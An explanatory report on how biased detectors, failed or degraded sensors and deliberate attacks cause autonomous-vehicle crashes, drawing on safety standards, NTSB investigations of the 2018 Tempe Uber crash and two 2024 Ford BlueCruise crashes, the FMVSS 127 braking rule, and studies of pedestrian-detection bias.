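# Algorithmic bias, sensor malfunction and adversarial attack as causes of injury and death in autonomous systems

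## What are the three causes, and how does an error reach a person?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a human command for each action. Examples include driving automation, aircraft flight control, industrial robots, automated insulin pumps and some weapons, as well as partial automation that a person has to supervise. These machines can injure or kill people through mechanical failure, such as a burst brake line. They can also do so while every motor and brake works, if the software has wrong information about the road, the flight path or the patient's blood sugar level. The software then computes an action that would be reasonable if that information were correct.

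Researchers and accident investigators have traced false pictures of a system's surroundings to three causes in particular. Algorithmic bias means that a model performs systematically worse on some groups of people or kinds of situation. A sensor malfunction is a fault that makes a sensor report a false value or none. An adversarial attack is deliberate manipulation of a system's input to make it err. Any of the three could keep a car's software from commanding the brakes as the car approaches a pedestrian at night. The software may have learned from too few images of people in wheelchairs, the radar may have failed, or someone at the roadside may be firing laser pulses at the car's sensors.

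### From the sensor to the brakes

The chain starts with the sensors. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and ultrasonic sensors as the main ones on a self-driving car, with satellite navigation, gyroscopes and accelerometers for other functions. These devices output measurements, such as a camera's grid of brightness values or a lidar's cloud of points, rather than identified objects such as pedestrians.

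Software turns those signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and classes. The sensors and this software together make up the perception system. The detector is the model in this software that finds objects such as pedestrians in a sensor's data. It gives each detection a score, and the system acts only on detections that score above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed objects. The detector's miss rate is the share of objects present that it fails to report. A tracker then links detections from one moment to the next, so that a shape at 30 metres and a shape at 29 metres are treated as one person walking. The planner predicts where each object will go and chooses a path and a speed. The steering, motor and brakes then carry out that choice, which engineers call actuation.

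Introductions to the subject usually reduce all this to a three-step loop of sense, plan and act. Curran and colleagues find the loop too coarse for security work because it leaves out parts of the system that an attacker can reach. One such part is the middleware, the software that carries sensor data to the programs that need it and schedules their work. Some of those programs have hard deadlines, meaning that a late result can be catastrophic, so even a correct detection is an error if it arrives too late.

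Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score just under the threshold, so the object list has no entry for her. The tracker has nothing to link, the planner computes a path as if the road were empty, and the car holds its speed. Every stage after the detector has worked correctly. The opposite error can also hurt people. If the list includes an obstacle that isn't there, the car can brake hard in front of a lorry.

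The three causes enter this chain at different places. Algorithmic bias occurs in the learned models, mainly in the detector, though a model that predicts how people move can also be biased. A sensor malfunction occurs at the first link, and the error passes to all later stages. Attacks can enter at the most places, because an attacker can change the scene in front of the car, feed a false signal into the sensor, or alter the data the sensor produces. For example, Curran and colleagues describe malicious code that changed sensor readings in Apollo 7.0, a version of the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and caused emergency braking or collisions.

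Many errors disappear before they can hurt anyone. The detector may find a missed pedestrian in the next camera frame, or another sensor may detect her. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, is meant to provide this second safeguard. A fooled detector is therefore weak evidence of danger until someone tests the whole vehicle. Curran and colleagues complain that experiments on attacks thoroughly check whether the attack deceives the sensor or the model, but rarely check whether the car then does anything dangerous.

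### Where one cause stops and another begins

Bias has two meanings in this field. In the statistical sense, a model is biased when it performs worse on some kind of case than on the rest, often because its training data included few examples of that kind. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024) note in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* that data from real-world driving tend to leave out rare, high-impact events. A model that performs worse on such an event, for example an overturned lorry across a motorway, is biased in this sense even though no social group is involved.

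In the social sense, bias is unfairness between groups of people. If a detector missed 2 in 100 adults and 6 in 100 children (invented figures), a child would be three times as likely as an adult to go undetected. A detector can be biased in one sense without the other. For example, it might miss men and women equally often but fail to detect either in a snowstorm at night. Both kinds of bias occur together when a group is rare in the data, as wheelchair users may well be. The term "algorithmic bias" covers both senses, since either can cause a car not to brake for a person in front of it.

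Sensor malfunction is distinct from sensor degradation, in which an intact sensor loses useful signal. A radar with a failed circuit has malfunctioned, while a camera facing a low sun, or obscured by fog or a film of dirt, still works but delivers little that a detector can use. The distinction affects the remedy, because a spare radar can replace a failed one, but a second camera of the same type, pointed at the same sun, gives the same white image.

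Engineers also use a broader term, functional insufficiency, for a hazard that arises even though every component works as specified, because the specification or the model does not cover the situation. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization. Its introduction lists some mundane things to check, including the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and whether vibration at a sensor's mounting position makes its output noisy. By this definition, most sensor degradation and most algorithmic bias are functional insufficiencies. A sensor malfunction is not, because a component has stopped working as specified.

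*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, from SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, draws a similar distinction. It uses "system failure" for a malfunction that keeps the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving, such as a camera fault that stops a steering feature from detecting lane markings. For features that a driver supervises, the term excludes momentary lapses caused by inherent design limits, so a supervised car that does not detect a lorry may not have had a system failure.

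An adversarial attack requires someone who intends the system to err. Curran and colleagues call an attack indirect when the attacker alters the surroundings, for instance with markings on the road, patterns projected onto signs, or clothing designed to hide its wearer from a detector. Many such patterns are adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has optimised to make a model misread them. In a direct attack, the attacker manipulates the sensor itself. Researchers have used lasers to add objects to a lidar's data or remove them, and infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference to disturb cameras. Feeding a sensor a false signal, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal, is called sensor spoofing. A sticker that a child puts on a stop sign for fun could cause the same misreading as one that an attacker computed, but it would be an accident because the child did not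 intend the error.

Algorithmic bias is a property of a model, sensor malfunction is a state of hardware, and an adversarial attack is a deliberate act. They can occur together. An attacker who designs a pattern is searching for a model's weak spots. A laser strong enough to damage a camera causes a malfunction. A failed lidar can leave a car dependent on a camera detector that performs badly in the dark. Anyone who counts accidents by cause therefore has to allow for overlap, apart from any dispute over whether an accident has a single root cause.

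Saffary and colleagues built their taxonomy from crash reports, drawing on a database that held 588 records in December 2022, and then tried it on 117 further reports from California. It has three categories and 15 classes, and allows for several elements acting in one crash, at once or in sequence. Unlike security researchers, they use "adversarial" in their title to mean anything that makes automated driving go wrong, intended or not, including failed sensors and poor maintenance.

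### Who has to catch the error

When an object is missing from the system's object list, the risk of injury depends a good deal on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how the driver and the system divide the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
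| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

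The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must see what the detector misses. From Level 3 upwards, the car has what SAE International calls an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task within its permitted conditions without a human watching the road. Automatic emergency braking is not on the scale because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

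These levels describe the role that designers expect each party to play. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver, so we can learn from a level number who should catch an error, but not whether anyone will. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has examined crashes involving driving automation since a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Its summary of that work, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, reports that Level 2 systems have considerable limitations in detecting hazards and that drivers can drift away from the driving task for extended periods. The design relies on the driver to notice hazards the system misses, but the system works steadily between misses, which leaves the driver with little to do.

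The weak point of automated driving systems is an error they don't detect. At Level 3, the system must issue a request to intervene when it detects a failure in itself or is about to leave its permitted conditions, and it can keep driving for at least several seconds while the user takes over. At Levels 4 and 5, it must bring the car to a safe stop without help. Both safeguards work well enough when the system can tell that a radar has failed. A pedestrian missing from the system's object list triggers neither, because nothing in the data indicates that anything is wrong. A functional insufficiency or a well-made attack can therefore go undetected by a Level 4 system, with no person monitoring it. A car still under test may carry a safety driver, but the NTSB found that these drivers too can grow complacent and distracted.

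In the cars that people buy, the driver is still responsible for catching almost all errors. BMW and Mercedes-Benz have sold Level 3 systems, but according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), high cost, weak demand and the maker's liability at Level 3 and above have made them hard to justify. BMW is dropping its system from the revised 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. Both companies are concentrating on hands-free Level 2 systems, where the driver stays responsible. Level 4 exists mainly as a taxi service, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses the robotaxis of the US company Waymo as the current example. Machines outside road traffic have no SAE level, but they also differ in whether a person can catch their errors. For example, a pilot may be able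 to overrule a flight computer, while a sleeping patient cannot check an insulin pump.

### How vehicle engineering divides the ground

Carmakers deal with these causes under three separate standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers both random hardware failures, such as a burnt-out chip, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake. Engineers who apply it assume that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 does not rely on that assumption and covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing the risk of attack over a vehicle's life, from concept to decommissioning.

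A car's failure to detect a pedestrian can therefore fall under any of the three standards, depending on the cause. If the radar failed, ISO 26262 applies. If the radar and camera worked but the detector could not recognise the pedestrian, ISO 21448 applies, and its introduction specifically mentions machine learning as a source of hazards that occur without any fault. If someone attacked the car through a security weakness, ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

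These categories partly overlap. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but separates the two because they require different measures. Its overview of hazards assigns weather and electromagnetic interference to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. The overview has a row for insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, where algorithmic bias would belong, but none for unequal performance between groups of people, so a manufacturer could work through the list without ever comparing miss rates for adults and children.

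In December 2024, ISO published a fourth document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). This Publicly Available Specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It adds a causal model of how errors arise in those parts, from which engineers derive safety requirements. It treats training data much like a physical component, to be specified, analysed for safety, verified and maintained. It also calls for an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, which the developer must re-examine while the cars are on the road. It doesn't set detailed requirements for the product or the process, because ISO considers them impossible to write when applications vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. Each project must therefore show in its own assurance argument that its detector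 is good enough.

Most of these documents are in their first edition, and some are already due for change. ISO sells the 2018 editions of the parts of ISO 26262 and lists the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 as current. It marked ISO 21448 "to be revised" in October 2025 and did the same with ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The levels of driving automation are also under review. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry at the German standards body, gives August 2023 as the start of work on a successor to the ISO version of J3016.

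## How does a perception error become a fatal collision?

A car can hit a person or vehicle that its sensors have already detected. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car's radar detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car killed her. In Philadelphia in 2024, a Ford's software registered a stopped car 0.4 seconds before the Ford hit it. Neither system braked hard before the collision. A detection must pass further tests before the software acts on it, and engineers make those tests strict so that cars do not brake for things that are not there.

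### Setting the confidence threshold

A vehicle with a low confidence threshold brakes for things that only resemble obstacles. Truck drivers have told US regulators about automatic braking for the shadow of an overpass or for guardrails in a curve, according to *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the trucking publication Land Line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of those trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane, where the next vehicle could hit them.

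The rarer real obstacles are, the more false alarms a car must accept to avoid missing one. Suppose a car on a motorway passes 1,000 harmless stationary objects, such as signs and bridge supports, for every stopped vehicle in its lane (all figures in this example are invented). With a low threshold for classing an object as a stopped vehicle, the software recognises 95 in 100 stopped vehicles but also mistakes 1 in 100 harmless objects for one. The car then brakes falsely ten times for every stopped vehicle. Raising the threshold until only 1 in 10,000 harmless objects is mistaken for one cuts this to one false braking per ten stopped vehicles, but the software may then recognise only 60 in 100 stopped vehicles. A better detector or an extra sensor can reduce both false braking and missed vehicles, which moving the threshold cannot do.

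Decision theory offers a rule for where to put the threshold. Let p be the probability that an object is a real obstacle, M the harm from failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an obstacle does 1,000 times as much harm as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake once the probability of an obstacle reaches 0.1%. A false warning chime does much less harm than a false emergency stop at motorway speed, so the car can sound a warning at a lower probability than it brakes.

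M depends on whether a driver would brake when the system doesn't. If an attentive driver would brake for 99 of every 100 obstacles that the system misses, M falls to 10 times F, and the threshold rises to about 9%. If the driver is looking at a phone, that threshold is about 90 times too high. This calculation is simplified, since a detector's score is not always a true probability. But in the Tempe crash and in both Ford crashes described below, the designers relied on a person to catch what the software missed, and that person was not paying attention to the road.

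### Radar and stationary objects

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the requirements Ford set for warning and braking in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The car's forward collision warning alerts the driver, and its automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. For AEB, the software combines radar and windscreen camera data and rates its confidence in the result from 0 to 5. AEB engages only at 5. The warning has no confidence threshold and can sound based on radar data alone if the object is moving.

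The restriction to moving objects has to do with how radar works. Radar measures distance and relative speed accurately, but direction, particularly height, much less precisely. To a car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), a stopped car, a roadside sign and an overhead bridge all approach at that speed. A moving lorry stands out because its speed differs from that of the background. A one-degree error in direction shifts an object's apparent position by about half a metre at 30 metres but 2.6 metres at 150 metres, which can be enough to place a roadside sign in the traffic lane. The software therefore needs the camera to confirm that an echo comes from a vehicle, and at night the camera may not be able to do this until the car is close.

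Ford's adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, but above 65 mph it does not slow down for a detected vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it was concerned about sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge abutments, and about the effect on surrounding traffic. It believes the rest of the industry weighs the risk similarly. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but does not mention the 65 mph rule. A driver who is used to the car slowing down behind traffic has little reason to expect that it won't slow down for a parked car.

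### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), killing her. Uber's self-driving unit had fitted the Volvo with an experimental automated driving system that used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the system recorded.

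The software assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. For example, it usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, so the new prediction did not account for how the object had been moving.

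| Seconds before impact | Speed of the car (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
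| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the car's lane. For about four seconds the software predicted that she would either stand still or move along the neighbouring lane, neither of which would have put her in the car's path. The software could have detected her sideways movement from her successive positions if it had kept using them.

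It also never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalkers, people who cross outside a crosswalk. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, with Herzberg partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later it could no longer steer around her, and it registered an emergency for the first time.

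Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, a delay called action suppression. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over, but the software did not sound an alert when the delay began.

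After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 1.2 seconds left, the car could not stop within those limits, because braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

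If the car had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, it might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Based on its recorded speeds, it was then about 73 feet (22 metres) from the point of impact. Tempe police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet if the brakes took effect at once. Brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so the car would have needed more distance than that to stop.

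The Volvo XC90 has its own automatic emergency braking (AEB), but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its AEB would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the result might have been worse on a real road at night.

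Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and braked to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's own estimate that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. That estimate is compatible with the radar first detecting her 5.6 seconds before impact.

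The crash fits algorithmic bias in the statistical sense, because the software handled people who crossed away from a crosswalk worse than more typical road users. It was not a sensor malfunction, since the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and nothing in the NTSB's account points to an attack. Engineers had written much of the software's weakness with these pedestrians into its rules on goals and tracking history, which more training data would not have changed. The unsteady classification may have had a different cause. People pushing bicycles across a dark road were probably rare in the training data, but the crash record shows only what the classifier produced, not why. The broader term "functional insufficiency" covers both flawed rules and gaps in training data.

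Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. That many trips can show that a car handles ordinary traffic on a particular road, but they give little evidence of how it handles events as rare as this one.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

The two Ford crashes happened eight days apart, and both cars were running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was dry, straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda an estimated 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The Ford's driver was looking mostly at the screen showing his navigation.

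AEB was on, but the Ford's airbag module recorded that the system never requested braking. Another module should have stored camera images, detections and confidence levels, but it recorded nothing about this crash. Ford thinks a sudden loss of power may be the reason. The car certainly did not brake, but it is unknown whether its radar or camera ever detected the Honda.

Investigators recovered much more from the second car. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, it hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph. According to the police, the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the Elantra while the other was getting out of it. The Ford's driver, who had been drinking and was probably using her phone, should have been able to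 see the Elantra for about 5 seconds before the crash.

The NTSB published the car's perception log, which has a reading every 0.2 seconds. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the log lists a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right, probably a car in the next lane. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, it lists no vehicle. The Elantra appears as a stationary vehicle at 0.4 seconds, but with a confidence of 0, and the confidence is still 0 at impact.

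The forward camera's own threat signal remained at "not detected" throughout, and the system reported no blockage of the camera. Yet an image the camera stored one second before impact is clear enough for a human investigator to recognise a car about 100 feet ahead in the lane, with what looks like a person on its left side.

At 72 mph a car covers 105.6 feet per second, so the Ford was about 42 feet (13 metres) from the Elantra with 0.4 seconds left. The log gives 49 feet, possibly because its time steps are coarse. Even a confidence of 5 would have achieved little by then, because immediate braking at 0.9 g would have slowed the car only to about 63 mph over 42 feet. To stop before reaching the Elantra, the Ford would have had to start braking about 190 feet away, a point it passed 1.8 seconds before the impact.

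The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react, and the log does not show whether the warning sounded. The system could not issue a warning from radar alone because the Elantra was not moving, and the camera contributed nothing until the end. The Ford's cruise control would not have slowed it either, because it was travelling above 65 mph.

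Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current AEB based on radar and a camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in such conditions, citing high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The NTSB likewise concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems. It added that at 45 mph the systems in the Philadelphia crash would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

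By this account, the Philadelphia crash resulted from a functional insufficiency. It is also an example of algorithmic bias in the broad statistical sense, since the system performs worse on stationary vehicles at high speed in the dark than on ordinary moving traffic. But part of the problem was deliberate, because Ford chose the 65 mph rule and the strict AEB threshold to limit false alarms.

The San Antonio crash probably belongs in the same category, although the evidence is weaker. Investigators found no mechanical defect that predated the crash, but without a perception log they could not check for a momentary sensor fault. Nothing in the NTSB's account of either crash suggests an attack.

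### The US braking standard

When Ford built these cars, no US regulation set a minimum performance for AEB. Twenty manufacturers had promised in 2016 to fit it to nearly all new cars, and by the end of 2023 each had it on at least 95% of its vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. Critics argue, however, that only regulation can guarantee that AEB works.

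NHTSA issued such a regulation in May 2024, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. It applies to new passenger cars and light trucks weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, set out its main requirements:

- The car must avoid a collision with a vehicle ahead in its lane completely at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
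- It must brake automatically when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, at speeds up to 90 mph.
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph.

The two Fords were travelling between 62 and 90 mph, where the standard requires braking but not complete avoidance. Braking in that range still removes much of the force of a collision, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Suppose a car starts braking at a distance that is just enough to stop it from 62 mph. If it brakes equally hard over the same distance from a higher speed v, it hits the obstacle at:

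√(v² − 62²)

This would have slowed the car from 74.7 mph to about 42 mph before impact in San Antonio, and from 72.4 mph to about 37 mph in Philadelphia. In both cases the car would have had less than a third of its original kinetic energy left. The actual impact in San Antonio took 34 mph off the Ford's speed. If that loss is proportional to impact speed, an impact at 42 mph would have taken off about 19 mph.

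The Honda's driver, who was wearing a seat belt, might have survived that. The two men in Philadelphia would have been at greater risk because one was outside his car and the other only partly inside, and an impact at 37 mph could still have killed them. If the Ford had kept to the 45 mph limit, the same braking would have stopped it in little more than half the distance.

Major manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate by 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents the postponement as settled, but it describes a notice of proposed rulemaking. The proposal would also set procedures for verifying that AEB can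 detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver.

NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, asked a federal court in January 2025 to review it, and the case is still pending. The Alliance considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic and argues that cars built to meet it would behave erratically. Its objection is partly about the confidence threshold. A manufacturer that cannot improve its detector enough could pass the test by making the car brake on weaker evidence, which would cause more false braking.

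Recent tests partly support the industry's doubts. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that in NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 model-year cars, AEB performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. The agency is also concerned that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles under the current timetable, and so would be barred from selling them.

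## How does skewed training data make a system miss some people more often?

People pushing bicycles across dark roads, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe, were probably rare in the training data of Uber's software. Training adjusts a detector's parameters to reduce its average error on labelled images. A group that makes up little of the data has little influence on that average, so a detector can do well in training and still miss many members of the group.

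### Minimising the average error

Let θ stand for the detector's parameters, N for the number of people in the training images and ℓᵢ(θ) for the detector's error on person i. Training searches for the θ that minimises the average error:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Now sort the people into groups. If group g has n_g members and an average error of L_g(θ), the same quantity is:

L(θ) = Σ_g (n_g/N) × L_g(θ)

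Each group's error counts in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose 98% of the people in the images are adults and 2% are children, and a change to the parameters has these effects (all figures invented):

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 10% | 30% | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 30 = 10.4% |
| After the change | 9% | 60% | 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 60 = 10.02% |

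Among 10,000 people, the detector now finds 98 more adults and misses 60 more children. The average miss rate has fallen, so training keeps the change. When 98% of the people are adults and 2% are children, a gain of one percentage point in the detection rate for adults outweighs any loss of less than 49 points for children.

The example simplifies training by treating it as a direct trade-off between groups. A large neural network can often fit both the adults and the children in its training images. But with so few examples of children, it may memorise those 200 and still miss a new child in a different coat or posture. Giving children more weight in the average can correct a trade-off that favours adults, but it can't supply the missing examples.

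A model's training distribution is the mix of cases in the data it learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between that mix and the cases encountered in use, and it can cause a change that appeared to improve the model to make it worse. For example, if 40% of the people near the road outside a school were children, the changed detector from the table would miss 29.4% of people there, compared with 18% before the change.

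Children are rare in pedestrian datasets. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) counted 7% children in a set of test photographs from the French institute INRIA, although 18% of France's population was under 15. Even a random sample would include fewer children than adults, and Brandão points out that many children are at school during working hours.

### Small bodies, unusual poses and wrong labels

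Some groups are harder to detect even when the training data is balanced. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person of height H metres at a distance of Z metres appears 1,000 × H/Z pixels tall. An adult of 1.7 metres appears 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, but a child of 1.1 metres only at 22 metres. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers those 12 metres in 0.9 seconds. At equal distance, the child also fills only about 42% as many pixels as the adult, because area shrinks with the square of height.

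Detections of pedestrians who appear small in the image also fail the usual test more easily. Researchers count a pedestrian as detected if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. A box 20 pixels wide fails if it is 7 pixels too far to the side, while a box 60 pixels wide can be off by almost 20 pixels and still pass.

Pose also affects how often a system misses someone. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked 17 joints on each body, so a program could use the angles between joints to determine whether someone's legs were together or their elbows bent. The table gives the average differences at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

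| Pose missed more often | Compared with | Difference in miss rate (percentage points) | Shares of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 | 38.9% and 61.1% |
| Straight elbows | Bent elbow | 4.9 | 74.7% and 25.3% |
| Side view | Front view | 3.0 | 31.3% and 38.6% |
| Side view | Back view | 6.3 | 31.3% and 30.1% |

Rarity could explain the result for legs but not for elbows, where the detectors did worse on the pose that was three times as common. They also did best on back views, the rarest of the three views. These shares describe the test images, and the detectors' training data may have had a different mix. Still, some poses are probably harder to recognise. A person standing upright with legs together and arms down forms a narrow vertical shape, somewhat like a post.

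Body size did not explain these differences. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the comparison using only people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction and no average changed by more than 1.5 points. The side-view result is the most worrying for road safety because a person seen from the side is often crossing in front of the car.

Hidden legs had a larger effect on the miss rate than any pose. The average miss rate was 21.1 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, an ear or the nose. Parked cars typically hide the lower body, and a bonnet that covers an adult's legs can cover most of a small child.

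Labelling errors can add to the problem. If an annotator overlooks a child half hidden behind a car, the training program treats her pixels as background and penalises the detector for finding her. The same mistake in the test data makes a correct detection count as a false alarm, and if the detector misses her, the miss isn't counted. Annotators are most likely to overlook people who appear small, dark or partly covered, who are also harder for detectors to find.

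### One threshold for everyone

A detector that gives children lower scores than adults will miss more of them at any confidence threshold. In an invented example, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.15, centred on 0.70 for adults and 0.55 for children. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector misses 2% of adults and 16% of children. If engineers raise the threshold to 0.55 to reduce false braking, it misses 16% of adults and 50% of children. The gap grows from 14 to 34 points although the model hasn't changed.

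Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured this effect by running every detector at four thresholds. CSP, a detector built for pedestrians, had a miss rate 5.8 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than from the back at a threshold of 0, and 13.6 points higher at 0.75. Its overall miss rate rose from 12.6% to 52.2%. A gap can shrink at very high thresholds because the detector misses most people in both groups.

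The braking rule in the previous section can also treat the two groups unequally. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of a person for adult-sized shapes but a 60% chance for child-sized ones, a car with a threshold of 0.3 needs twice as high a probability to brake for a child. Engineers can't give children their own threshold, because the software can't identify a faint shape as a child until it has detected the child. They could correct the scores of all small shapes, but the car would then brake unnecessarily more often for bollards and litter bins.

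### Tests with the same gaps

Developers often take their test images from the same source as their training images. On a test set with 2% children, the harmful change in the first table would look like progress, because the overall miss rate would fall from 10.4% to 10.02%. A test set with no wheelchair users can't measure the miss rate for them.

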